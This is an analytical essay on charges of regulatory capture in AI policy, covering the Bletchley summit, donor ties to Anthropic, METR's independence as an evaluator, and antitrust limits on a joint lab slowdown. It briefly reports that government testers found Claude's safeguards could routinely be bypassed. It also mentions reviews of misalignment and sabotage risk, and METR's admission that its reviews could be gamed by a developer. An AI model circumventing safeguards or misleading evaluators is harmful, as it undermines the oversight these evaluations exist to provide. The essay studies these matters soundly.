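On 30 October, more than 100 organisations and individuals told Sunak in an open letter that the summit was "a missed opportunity". Connected by Data coordinated the letter with the Trades Union Congress and the Open Rights Group, according to its *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a "missed opportunity"* (2023). The signatories complained that the summit had marginalised the communities and workers most affected by AI. UNI Global Union, a trade union federation that signed the letter, quoted a passage calling the event "overly focused on speculation about the remote 'existential risks' of 'frontier' AI systems". The signatories added that the companies that built those systems were now trying to shape the rules.

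The Citizens, a journalistic non-profit, made a more personal accusation the same day. Its investigation, published in Byline Times as *Inside the UK's Frontier Artificial Intelligence Taskforce* (2023), described ties between members of the government's AI taskforce, the labs and the effective altruism movement. It also pointed readers to a Politico story about the influence of "Silicon Valley doomers" on Sunak's plans. The article combined the distraction and barrier versions of the charge, arguing that the technology giants had a lot to gain from moving attention off their present conduct and "pulling up the drawbridge" behind them.

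The complaint about the guest list is easy to support, since the government chose to hold a small event. Beforehand, it held a roundtable with civil society groups and partnered with the Royal Society, the British Academy and others on events, but attending a workshop in October is a poor substitute for attending the summit. It is harder to establish whether the labs chose the subject.

### How the government chose its focus

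The table separates what official records document from what journalists have reported and what critics infer.

| Date in 2023 | Step | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 13 February | OpenAI demonstrates a model to Sunak | Documented |
| Unknown | Hassabis briefs Sunak on whether AI is an existential threat | Reported |
| 24 May | Sunak discusses risks, including existential ones, with the heads of three labs | Documented |
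| 24 May | Sunak raises the risks himself, to his visitors' surprise | Reported |
| 7 June | The government announces the summit | Documented |
| 12 June | Ian Hogarth, an investor in Anthropic, becomes chair of the taskforce | Documented |
| July | Four companies define "frontier" models | Documented |
| 1 August | Matt Clifford becomes Sunak's representative for the summit | Documented |
| 7 September | The taskforce adds "Frontier" to its name | Documented |
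| 25 October | The government publishes its paper on frontier risks | Documented |
| Unknown | The labs ask for a narrow summit and get one | Inferred |

The most important step was the meeting on 24 May between Sunak and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. They discussed risks "ranging from disinformation and national security, to existential threats", as well as voluntary safety measures, according to their joint statement, which the UK government published as *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023).

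The statement doesn't reveal who raised existential threats. TIME's *Inside the U.K.'s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025) says it was Sunak. According to two people with knowledge of the meeting, the visitors had been talking politely about economic opportunities when he said he wanted to discuss the risks. He asked why they had signed a declaration comparing AI to pandemics and nuclear war. He then invited them to the summit and got them to agree to let his government test their models before release.

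If *TIME*'s account is right, the labs didn't come to Downing Street to ask for a summit on extinction. But the declaration became public on 30 May, six days after the meeting. Either the lab heads had signed it early and Sunak knew, or *TIME*'s sources were mixing up two conversations. The New Statesman (2026) reported that Hassabis briefed Sunak in 2023 about whether AI posed an existential threat, but didn't give a month. If that briefing came before the 24 May meeting, Sunak may have been raising with the labs a worry he got from one of them.

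The meeting records are inconsistent too. The Advisory Committee on Business Appointments' *Advice Letter* (2025) on Sunak's later job at Microsoft lists a meeting with all three labs on 24 April about the risks of frontier AI. The committee's letter on his job at Anthropic mentions only the May meeting, so "April" may be a mistake.

Two weeks after the May meeting, the UK government announced the summit in *UK to host first global summit on Artificial Intelligence*. The announcement cited the experts' warning of the previous week and Sunak's talks with the G7 and the labs, and included praise from Hassabis and Amodei. In October, Sunak (2023) quoted the extinction statement in *Prime Minister's speech on AI* and argued that leaders have a responsibility to act when so many of the biggest developers "themselves warn of these risks".

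Sunak's speech is the best evidence that the labs influenced the agenda, because he gave their warnings as a reason for his policy. This kind of influence would be hard to forbid, because a prime minister would be negligent to ignore a manufacturer's public statement that its product might kill people.

### Hogarth, Clifford and the taskforce

Hogarth's investments gave critics a more concrete conflict of interest to cite. *Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests*, a register kept by Britain's science and technology department, lists four holdings within the taskforce's scope: Anthropic, the safety company Conjecture, the security company Lakera and the model developer Stability AI. Hogarth sold the first three at their June 2023 value so that he couldn't profit from events after his appointment. He also arranged not to profit personally from Stability AI.

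These are strict terms, but the public couldn't see them at the time. Munby (2023), the department's most senior civil servant, told a House of Lords committee less than two weeks before the summit that the agreement with Hogarth was commercially sensitive and that she was still "putting in place" measures for each holding. The department first published the register on 18 October 2024, almost a year after the summit (DSIT, *Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests*, 2024).

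Clifford's ties were less direct. Byline Times reported that Hassabis and his DeepMind co-founder Mustafa Suleyman had invested in Entrepreneur First, the company Clifford co-founded to help people start technology businesses. DSIT's *Matt Clifford's declared outside interests* adds that a member of his family worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a non-profit research organisation, and had been seconded to the department. It also lists shares in Faculty, which OpenAI had chosen as its technical partner in Britain. Clifford agreed to sell the shares when he took another government post in January 2025.

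None of this shows that either man changed the summit's subject to suit a lab. Sunak had announced a summit on AI safety before Hogarth took up his post and almost two months before Clifford became Sunak's representative. They could have influenced how narrowly officials defined the subject, but no published document attributes that decision to them.

The taskforce's purpose did change. In May, Sunak and the lab heads discussed it mainly as a way to improve public services with AI, though it would also work on safety. By September, its mission was to evaluate risks at the frontier of AI, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Taskforce* (2023). The report listed partners such as the Center for AI Safety and ARC Evals, which had tested models for OpenAI and Anthropic.

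Hogarth wrote in that report that when he arrived in June, the department employed one frontier AI researcher, with three years' experience. This is the dependence on industry knowledge that McCarty describes.

But the taskforce's first advisory board doesn't look like one the labs chose. Three of its seven members were national security officials, including the head of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. One was a family doctor. Only two were AI researchers, Yoshua Bengio and former OpenAI employee Paul Christiano. Security officials had their own reasons to care about biological weapons and cyberattacks, and would probably have pushed for those subjects even if lab chief executives had never mentioned extinction.

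### Where the word "frontier" came from

The government's use of the term "frontier AI" is a test of the labs' influence that doesn't depend on anyone's biography. Its June announcement already called the three companies "frontier AI labs". "Frontier AI Regulation", an academic paper cited in GovAI's *Annual Report 2023*, followed in July and had co-authors who worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Later that month, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. The government used the term before either of these, although its officials could have picked it up from the labs in May.

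According to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Safety Summit Faces Criticisms for Narrow Focus*, the four companies defined frontier models as those that "exceed the capabilities currently present in the most advanced existing models". Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, objected that such a term "excludes the existing models from governance, regulation, and attention". He was right about the companies' wording, because a rule that covers only models better than the best existing ones would not apply to any product already on sale.

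Officials had probably seen the companies' definition, because their own also refers to models that "can perform a wide variety of tasks". But they changed "exceed" to "match or exceed", which brought the labs' best existing models into the summit's scope. That small change is good evidence that the government didn't simply adopt the companies' definition. The change didn't help people harmed by ordinary software, such as a program that screens benefit claims, because either definition excluded most such systems from the summit.

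*Frontier AI*, the UK government's discussion paper, is also weak evidence for the charge. Its named reviewers included Bengio and Christiano, but also Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist known for criticising exaggerated claims about AI. The reviewers only gave comments, and the government stated that the paper didn't represent their views.

### Other reasons for a narrow summit

Officials said they kept the scope narrow to avoid duplicating work on other harms by the OECD, the Council of Europe, the G7 and the Global Partnership on AI. This explanation is convenient but plausible. A British summit on bias and privacy would have had to compete with the EU's nearly finished AI Act, while no government had yet taken the lead on catastrophic risk.

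Sunak wanted Britain to lead on AI safety. Bloomberg's *Rishi Sunak Finds US Reluctant to Give Ground on AI Safety* (2023) described the summit as an attempt to put the country at the forefront, and reported that Washington was unwilling to cede much leadership. The US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, used the summit to announce an American safety institute. Sunak also hoped for investment. In his October speech he said that making Britain a leader in safe AI would attract jobs, and OpenAI and Anthropic had both opened London offices that spring.

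Sunak had to persuade other governments to accept his emphasis. *U.K. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak pushes countries to label AI as capable of "catastrophic harm"* (Milligan and Deutsch, 2023) reports that he was pressing them to use that phrase two weeks before the summit. He would have had less reason to make this diplomatic effort if he had merely been lending his name to the labs' project.

China's attendance may also have favoured a short list of risks. Sunak said there could be no serious strategy without trying to engage all the leading AI powers. The United States and China could more easily agree that terrorists shouldn't get help with biological weapons than agree about surveillance or workers' rights. This is an inference, since no published document gives it as the reason for the summit's scope.

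Scientists outside the labs were giving similar advice, as Hinton and Bengio did in public throughout 2023. Byline Times questioned Bengio's independence because Mila, the research institute he founded in Montreal, had received about $10 million from Google since 2016. The funding is fair to disclose, but Bengio's harsh criticism of the labs since then suggests that it did not buy Google a friendly adviser.

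These explanations don't rule out the labs' influence. Sunak could have wanted a diplomatic success, listened to security officials and also taken the subject from Hassabis. But the explanations make it hard to show that the summit would have been very different if the labs had kept quiet, which a critic would have to show under Carpenter and Moss's standard.

### What the companies gained and gave up

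The labs' clearest gain was that Britain passed no law. Sunak said in October that Britain's answer was "not to rush to regulate", and asked how anyone could write sensible laws for something they didn't yet understand. Yew and Judge would recognise the argument that the science is too immature for binding rules. However, the summit didn't create this light-touch policy, which the government had set out in a white paper in March 2023, two months before the Downing Street meeting, though it may have made the policy easier to keep.

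Investors who opposed AI regulation also had access to Sunak. His meeting records show that he met Andreessen Horowitz in April 2023 to discuss investing in Britain. On 8 April 2024 he met OpenAI to discuss AI safety and Andreessen Horowitz to discuss Britain's "pro-innovation approach" to the safety of AI models.

In return for their seats at Bletchley, the labs let the government examine unreleased models. Perrigo (2023), in *Inside the U.K.'s AI Safety Summit*, noted that the details of this arrangement were thin, and *TIME* later reported how the labs and officials settled them. The government asked for the models' weights, which would have allowed deeper tests. The labs refused, and officials dropped the request because they would rather keep the companies friendly than risk losing access altogether. The labs agreed not to log the government's tests, so that they couldn't see what the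 testers were looking for.

The institute still became a check on the companies' claims. By January 2025 it had £100 million in public money, had hired researchers from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and had tested 16 models. With its American counterpart, it found that users could "routinely" get around the safeguards on a version of Claude. But it often didn't publish its results or reveal whether a company had acted on them, and it had no power to stop a release.

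This outcome fits the weak-rules version of the charge best. The labs got official recognition as responsible companies in return for accepting some testing they could have refused. There is very little evidence for the barrier version, because nobody had to obtain a licence. The best evidence for it is a roundtable summary in which the UK government recorded "particular concern" about the misuse of open models, but the same summary called for an open discussion of the benefits.

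Sunak said the institute would examine "all the risks", including bias. In February 2025 the Labour government that had replaced his renamed it the AI Security Institute and said it wouldn't focus on bias. The signatories of the open letter could fairly see this as confirming their fears of distraction, although a different government made the change for its own reasons.

### The later summits

The next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, stayed fairly close to Bletchley's agenda. Sixteen companies promised to publish frameworks for managing severe risks. California later made this a legal requirement for the largest developers through SB 53, but Britain did not.

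France called its February 2025 summit in Paris the AI Action Summit and gave more attention to investment, jobs and access. The Advisory Committee on Business Appointments notes that 58 nations signed a statement there on "Inclusive and Sustainable" AI. Britain and the United States did not sign. Vance said he had come to talk about AI's opportunities, not its safety, and repeated his suspicion of incumbents that ask for regulation. India hosted the next summit, the AI Impact Summit, in New Delhi in February 2026. Its main themes included economic development and wider access.

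The labs attended the 2025 and 2026 summits too and still wanted to talk about catastrophic risk, but the subject changed with each host. This suggests that the host government has more control over a summit's agenda than the companies do. A critic could answer that companies facing stricter rules elsewhere had little reason to complain when governments turned from safety to investment.

### Jobs after office

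In October 2025 the Advisory Committee on Business Appointments, which vets the jobs that former British ministers take, published its advice on Sunak's paid, part-time posts at Microsoft and Anthropic. It barred him from using privileged information. For two years after leaving office, he could not lobby the British government for either company, advise on bids for its contracts or initiate contact with it on their behalf. His work had to be limited to strategy, economics and geopolitics. Sunak said he would give the pay to a charity he and his wife had founded.

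The committee found no sign that he had made decisions in office in the hope of either job. He had met Anthropic only once, at the May 2023 meeting, and said the company approached him after he stepped down as leader of the opposition. But the committee noted that some of his policies "could be seen as beneficial" to a company like Anthropic. The two-year conditions ran out in July 2026, though as an MP he is still banned from paid lobbying.

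Sunak's chief of staff, Liam Booth-Smith, had joined Anthropic's external affairs team a few months earlier. The Advisory Committee on Business Appointments reported that he attended the May 2023 meeting as a silent observer and later applied for an advertised job. It also barred him from dealing with the British government on Anthropic's behalf for two years after he left Downing Street.

Clifford followed in September 2026, to lead Anthropic's work with governments outside North America, according to The Stack. He planned to remain chair of ARIA, a public agency that funds research, much of it related to AI. The chair of the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee called holding both roles "a clear conflict of interest", and Clifford resigned from the agency on 7 September (Times Higher Education's *Matt Clifford resigns as Aria chair over Anthropic role* (2026)).

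The prime minister who called the summit, his chief of staff and his representative for the event have all gone to work for Anthropic, one of the three labs invited to Downing Street. The jobs are weak evidence of a bargain in 2023, because they came two or three years later and Sunak's post at Microsoft shows that other technology companies wanted him too. The greater danger is to future policy, because officials who now deal with Anthropic know that the company hires people who have held their jobs.

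## Who funds the people who warn and the people who accuse

Donors who invested in Anthropic fund a good deal of the work on catastrophic risks from AI. Several of the people who call that work a bid for regulatory capture also have investments in AI. Each side cites the other's financial interests as a reason to doubt the other's claims.

### Donors with stakes in Anthropic

Critics mostly have two sources of money in mind. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna, supply most of the money for Coefficient Giving, a grant-maker formerly called Open Philanthropy. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, gives much of his money on the recommendation of the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

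Both men backed Anthropic at the start. Anthropic (2021) announced its first large funding round, of $124 million, in May of that year. Tallinn led it, and Moskovitz and Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, took part. Tallinn also joined the next round, which Anthropic said was led by Sam Bankman-Fried, then head of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. Neither announcement gives the size of anyone's stake.

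Coefficient Giving's grants are large for such a small field. *Funders*, a list published by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, includes its grants of $22.7 million in October 2026 and $8.5 million in April 2025. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) also points out that Holden Karnofsky, who used to run the foundation, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei.

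A donor who owns part of an AI company could make money by paying for warnings if they raised the company's value enough. Suppose the donor owns 0.5 percent of a company worth $1 trillion, roughly what Gyges thinks Anthropic is worth, and spends $1 billion on advocacy. The stake is worth $5 billion, so the donor profits only if the advocacy raises the company's value by more than 20 percent. With a 5 percent stake, the rise would only have to exceed 2 percent. The motive is therefore possible, but how plausible it is depends on the size of the donors' stakes, which the announcements don't give.

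Moskovitz's stake in Anthropic can't explain why he became interested in AI risk. Open Philanthropy, which he funds, was already paying for work on AI risk in 2017, when it gave OpenAI $30 million, four years before he invested in Anthropic. His stake could still affect which policies he prefers to fund now.

### What a funding tie can show

A funding tie shows that a donor had an opportunity to influence someone. It can also point to a selection effect, in which a donor changes a debate without changing anyone's mind, by funding people who already agree with the donor.

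Suppose 100 qualified people want to advise Congress on AI, and 30 of them think catastrophic risk is the most urgent issue. A donor who paid for 20 advisers without regard to their views would fund about 6 from that group. A donor who shared the group's view might pick 15. All 20 advisers would be sincere and nobody would have told them what to say, but lawmakers would get a distorted idea of what experts think.

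Neither effect makes the advisers' claims false. A tie matters more for an evaluator who has seen confidential evidence than for a columnist, because readers can check the columnist's argument but have to take the evaluator's conclusions on trust.

### The Horizon fellows

Bordelon (2023) reported in the Politico investigation *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* that Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows. They worked in key congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks through a fellowship run by the nonprofit Horizon Institute for Public Service. Bordelon wrote that the wider network was pushing policymakers to put an AI apocalypse at the top of the agenda, which could crowd out other worries and benefit leading AI companies with ties to the network.

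The computer scientist Deborah Raji said that only some companies could cope with licensing, so it "concentrates existing monopolies and entrenches them even further". Mike Levine, a spokesman for Open Philanthropy, replied that Horizon was a separate organisation. According to The New American, he denied that the foundation had a say in how Horizon screened, trained and placed fellows. But he also said that Horizon's founders had started the fellowship as consultants to Open Philanthropy, until they could set up their own legal entity. A foundation can have influence without direct control by choosing an organisation whose judgement it trusts, and his reply doesn't address that.

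Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight thought it improper for fellows to work on policies their funder has an interest in, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. He described them as staffers the AI industry had inserted into Congress. That goes too far, since Open Philanthropy isn't an AI company, though its main donor did own part of one. Congress never passed the licensing law Raji feared, so the fellows can't have captured policy in that sense.

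The same Examiner article has better evidence of influence in the case of the RAND Corporation, a think tank. Its head, Jason Matheny, told an internal meeting in October 2023 that RAND's analyses had "informed new export controls and a key executive action" expected the following week. Matheny had also sat on Horizon's advisory board, and Coefficient Giving has funded a RAND programme. Still, like Olney's letter about the railway commission, the remark is one man's account, and the head of a think tank has reason to tell his staff that their work matters. Only the drafts of the order could show what RAND changed.

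Some people who want stricter rules have the opposite complaint about the donors. Holly Elmore, who campaigns for a pause in AI development, wrote in 2023 that many effective altruist institutions didn't want to fund public advocacy for a pause because they could lose influence with the labs. If she is right, the donors' money has made the safety movement milder, which would support the weak-rules version of the charge more than Raji's version.

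### How independent METR is

Amodei named the evaluator METR when he proposed putting outsiders inside every frontier company. METR began as part of the Alignment Research Center, which Open Philanthropy had funded, and became a separate nonprofit at the end of 2023. METR says it has never accepted funding from AI companies and can't take donations made by frontier lab employees or at their direction. It does accept free use of the labs' models, in the form of "significant free tokens". METR is not short of money without the labs. Its *Updates* lists about $71 million in commitments raised in the six months to August 2026.

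Some of METR's other money can be traced to Anthropic's early investors. METR lists support from Schmidt Sciences (Eric Schmidt's philanthropy) and gifts recommended by the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Gyges adds that METR received $10 million from a RAND programme that Coefficient Giving had funded. Gyges suspects that everyone expected the money to reach METR, but admits having no proof.

The personal ties are closer than the financial ones. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to lab employees, and that it worked from a research centre that also hosted lab staff. Curi (2026) reported in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that one of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face incident is married to Paul Christiano, who recently joined the board of OpenAI's foundation. METR said he joined after the investigation ended. Benton, the former Anthropic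 researcher who vouched for his colleagues' sincerity, went to work at METR.

METR also reviewed *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), which Karnofsky, a former funder of METR, co-wrote. Gyges argues that METR would probably have to withdraw from such work if it had to follow the rules for accountants, who can't audit people they have lived with or dated.

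It would be difficult to find evaluators with no ties. METR's founder, posting as elizabethbarnes, wrote that the group has to hire people who might otherwise work at frontier labs, because the labs' safety arguments increasingly depend on details of how they train their models. The conflict of interest remains, though, and a government agency would face the same shortage of experts without ties.

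An evaluator also needs to be able to publish a damaging result and keep its access afterwards. Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. METR does fairly well on financial independence but badly on operational independence, because it can't study an unreleased model unless the company gives it access. EconoTimes reported in *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) that Anthropic had supplied the six employees with equipment and workspace, and Gyges points out that Anthropic can also send them home.

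METR gained more freedom to publish in the autumn of 2026. The terms for its October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), let Anthropic veto publication or redact any part. Anthropic did neither, and METR changed none of its conclusions. For the November work, Anthropic could redact only non-public information, and METR could disclose that material had been redacted and whether any findings depended on it.

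Anthropic used that right extensively. It removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), saying that the evidence could help other developers move faster. This may be a good reason, since a lab that wants the whole field to slow down shouldn't publish methods for speeding up. But without that evidence, readers have to rely on METR's judgement, and that is when METR's ties matter most.

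### What METR's reviews found

The best evidence for METR's independence is what it has published about Anthropic. In May, METR (2026) criticised the company's February risk report for relying on a staff survey that gave little evidence about the overall risk. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a negative one. In October, Jurkovic and colleagues tentatively agreed that the risk from misaligned models was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They thought the company's report was far from adequate to rule out misalignment.

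METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) followed on 5 November. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's own early-warning threshold.

An evaluator trying to please Anthropic would be unlikely to have written this. Yet in both autumn reviews, METR agreed with the company that the risk was low, which was the point that mattered most commercially. An honest evaluator would also agree if the risk was low, so the reviews don't show how METR would behave if its findings threatened a major release. After reviewing the 2025 report, METR admitted that its practices wouldn't hold up against a developer trying to game the review.

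METR is also very small for the job. It has told the press that it has about 35 employees, according to Gyges, while Anthropic has thousands. METR looks independent enough to be a useful critic, but it lacks the independence of a bank examiner, the comparison Amodei used, because an examiner has legal powers and the bank can't decline the inspection.

### Erickson's column

Erick Erickson, a conservative columnist, combined most of these ties in The Patriot Post's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026). He ended by saying that Claude had written the piece, with only a few edits from him, and had concluded that there was a well-orchestrated campaign for capture. Claude's conclusion is not an admission by Anthropic, because Claude has no inside knowledge of the company's lobbying, and a chatbot asked to "pull the threads together" will probably report a connection.

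In the column, Erickson wrongly says that Moskovitz led Anthropic's first large funding round. Tallinn led it, but the correction doesn't weaken Erickson's case much, because Tallinn also funds safety groups. Erickson also claims more broadly that "the people who own Anthropic" pay for the movement to regulate it. That is true of two early investors, but Anthropic has had many others since, and Erickson gives no figures for what either man owns.

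Erickson also says that Anthropic "hired" METR. If METR takes no money from labs, "hired" is wrong, but he is right to object that Anthropic chose its own examiner. He predicts that start-ups would fail a federal approval process based on model size, but he overlooks the financial threshold in Anthropic's June framework, which would exempt most of them.

The column is weakest on Coxon's resignation. Erickson notes that the first three accounts to spread the news belonged to people whose groups had received money through the Survival and Flourishing Fund. This is not very surprising in a field with few donors. If, hypothetically, two-thirds of AI safety groups had received such money, three groups picked at random would all have received it about 30 percent of the time. Erickson also says that Coxon took a scholarship from Moskovitz's foundation in 2022, but that is weak evidence about why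 he left a job in 2026.

### The accusers' investments

The *New York Times* examined Sacks in much the same way in *Silicon Valley's Man in the White House Is Benefiting Himself and His Friends* (2025). It counted 708 technology investments in his financial disclosures, at least 449 of them in companies with ties to AI. His filings listed 438 of the 708 as software or hardware companies. The *Times* also reported that policies he supported could bring Nvidia as much as $200 billion in new sales.

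Sacks responded on X that five reporters had spent months looking for a conflict of interest and that he and his team had "debunked in detail" their accusations, according to The Block's *White House AI and crypto czar David Sacks rejects fresh conflict of interest claims*. He and his venture firm, Craft Ventures, have said they sold large parts of their AI and cryptocurrency holdings. But Gizmodo reported that in July 2025 Craft led or joined a $22 million funding round for Vultron, a start-up that makes AI tools for federal contractors. Vultron's announcement mentioned that Craft's co-founder was the White House's AI adviser.

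Sacks's many investments, like Moskovitz's stake, gave him an opportunity to profit from AI policy. They don't show that he made any particular decision to enrich himself, and they don't refute his argument that fifty different state laws would burden start-ups. But his conflict of interest while he was in the White House was more serious than a donor's, because he was helping to make policy for companies he partly owned, whereas a donor has to persuade an official first.

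Andreessen's interests are more mixed than his attack on "bootleggers" suggests. His firm led a funding round for Mistral in December 2023, about six weeks after one of its partners and several Mistral executives signed Mozilla's letter defending open models. But the firm has also invested in OpenAI, so it could gain from a barrier to entry that protected the leading labs. Its opposition to licensing is therefore slightly stronger evidence of sincerity than the same position would be from a firm that owned only start-ups.

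Meta and Nvidia have simpler reasons to like open models. Meta earns most of its money from advertising, so it can give models away and still benefit if they become cheap. Nvidia sells chips to whoever runs a model, and an open model can have thousands of operators. But Nvidia also sells to the closed labs, and would lose more from a general slowdown than from the failure of open models.

### Rules that would reduce the doubt

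Evaluators have tried different ways of handling funding. The comparison below draws on METR's website, Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy* and Apollo Research's published norms. Transluce and Apollo also test frontier models.

| | METR | Transluce | Apollo Research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fees from labs | None accepted | Allowed, but no paid evaluations so far | Normally charges the market rate |
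| Other money linked to labs | Refuses gifts from frontier lab employees | 32% of 2025 revenue came from Anthropic employees and 6% from OpenAI employees | Refuses grants and investments from companies it evaluates |
| Staff with a financial interest | Reduces conflicts where possible and discloses the rest | Excluded from the evaluation | Excluded from the evaluation |

Each funding model has a drawback. Apollo is paid regardless of what it finds, but it still needs clients to come back. METR avoids depending on clients by relying on philanthropists, some of whom invested in a company it reviews. Transluce got more than a third of its income from people whose wealth probably depends on the labs, which is known only because Transluce published the percentages.

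METR could go further by publishing how much each donor gave. Epoch AI lists the size and date of every donation of $70,000 or more, while METR's website lists donors without the amounts. A reader can't tell whether the money recommended by Tallinn's fund is 1 percent or 40 percent of METR's income. Donors would also have to disclose their stakes in AI companies, because their names mean little to a reader who doesn't know what they own.

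A public levy would do more. Labs could pay into a common fund, which an agency could use to pay evaluators and assign them at random. New York charges large developers for the cost of its regulator, and Anthropic's June framework suggested random assignment when the stakes are high. Labs would no longer choose their evaluators, who would no longer need donors with shares in the labs. But the agency would need protection from political pressure, because a White House that wanted to punish a company could otherwise choose an unfriendly evaluator or cut off a friendly one.

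Legislators could also stop labs from withdrawing an evaluator's access during a review. When evidence is redacted, a government official with no ties to either side could read the full version in confidence and report whether it supports the published conclusion.

Horizon and similar programmes could bar fellows from working on bills that would directly affect their funders' investments. Officials in Sacks's position could sell their AI holdings or stay out of AI policy. Private investors who campaign for or against AI rules have no general duty to publish their stakes, so reporters could count Sacks's investments but not those of Andreessen, Moskovitz or Tallinn.

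## Whether a joint slowdown by the leading labs would be a cartel

A cartel is a group of competitors who agree to limit production so they can charge more. In 2026 the leading AI labs asked the US government to help them slow down together. Sacks called that a cartel, and antimonopoly writers on the left were almost as hostile.

### From the petition to the second essay

The idea of a joint slowdown came up in an Anthropic Institute essay on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) quotes the essay's central offer, in which Anthropic said it expected to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same.

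On 28 July lab employees published the petition "Pacing the Frontier". It asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that ever became necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*), but did not say that it already was. Willison (2026) put the number of signatories at 1,324. They included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Ilya Sutskever of Safe Superintelligence, a much smaller lab that an incumbents' cartel would presumably want to hold back. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that Altman said the next day he had discussed the "need" to slow down, and argued that no lab could risk doing so alone.

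Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* followed on 12 September. He thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous ones. Now he believed that an extra year or two of safety research could greatly reduce the risk. Amodei proposed three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators ongoing access, like an employee's, so that they can check its training methods as well as its finished models. Anthropic committed itself to this immediately.
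2. Frontier companies in democratic countries coordinate on common safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress".
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

The cartel charge is about the second step, parts of which Amodei called "legally challenging". Karpf reported that Altman and Musk both responded favourably. *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic* (Mills, 2026) reports that on 21 September OpenAI called for international technical standards led by the United States. That was a milder request, since a standard can specify how labs test a model without limiting how fast they build the next one.

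In the second essay, on 30 November, Amodei asked Congress to write the slowdown into law, though he still considered a complete stop infeasible and undesirable. His most novel proposal was a compulsory wait before a company could use a new frontier model to help build its successor. Citing Reuters, Parekh (2026) reported in *AI* that the proposed legal wait was 60 to 90 days and that Anthropic had adopted a 14-day wait for itself. Anthropic also delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks.

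### Objections from the right and the left

Sacks replied to the September essay by arguing that any lab could slow down without permission, so a request to suspend antitrust law had to be a request to form a cartel.

Sacks was right about the law, and Anthropic's six-week delay shows that a lab can act alone. But Anthropic adopted only 14 days and wants 60 to 90 for everyone, which suggests it thinks it can do little alone. Sacks also suggested that the labs simply agree not to build superintelligence. This was odd advice from an opponent of the exemption, because antitrust law is harshest on agreements among competitors not to build something.

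The companies had asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reported that some senators had secured a narrow exemption for AI companies in the annual defence bill earlier in the year. Mills describes a bill from Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, that would let labs share information about threats. Such an exemption wouldn't let them agree to train more slowly.

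Hanley and Rao called the exemption request a ruse, but they also proposed a way to structure safety talks between labs until "real leadership arrives in Washington". Their objection to the exemption, like Merchant's to companies writing their own laws, holds even if the danger is real.

Karpf's criticism points to a motive. When Amodei proposed the slowdown, Anthropic was beating OpenAI, had just had two profitable quarters in a row and was preparing to go public. A slowdown then could have preserved its lead. Karpf also noted that Amodei was not worried enough to delay the share sale. That is a fair point about priorities, since the money could buy more computing power, but it doesn't show that the proposal was insincere.

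### What antitrust law allows

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, forbids contracts, combinations and conspiracies "in restraint of trade". Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the rule of reason, which weighs the benefits to competition against the harms. They treat a few kinds, such as agreements to limit output, as illegal per se, whatever the companies' reasons. Felstead thinks a joint pause could fall into this category, because the labs would be agreeing to stop developing and releasing products.

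A safety motive might not protect the labs even under the rule of reason. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would endanger the public. The Supreme Court called this "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead concedes that a court might treat an AI pause more leniently, since a catastrophe would mostly hurt people who had bought nothing from the labs. But a company's lawyers would still have to consider the risk of years of litigation and damages of three times the plaintiffs' losses.

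The legal risk depends on how the slowdown is arranged. Felstead discusses a proposal by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which a developer pauses work on a model that fails a safety test, and other developers pause work on similar models until someone has fixed the problem. If each lab decides for itself whether to pause, there is little legal risk. If each signs a separate contract with the same auditor, the arrangement is easier to defend than a direct agreement, although one company's failed test would still stop another company's work. A binding agreement among the labs carries the most risk. A plaintiff would use the same commitments, inspections and penalties that enforce a pause to prove that an agreement existed.

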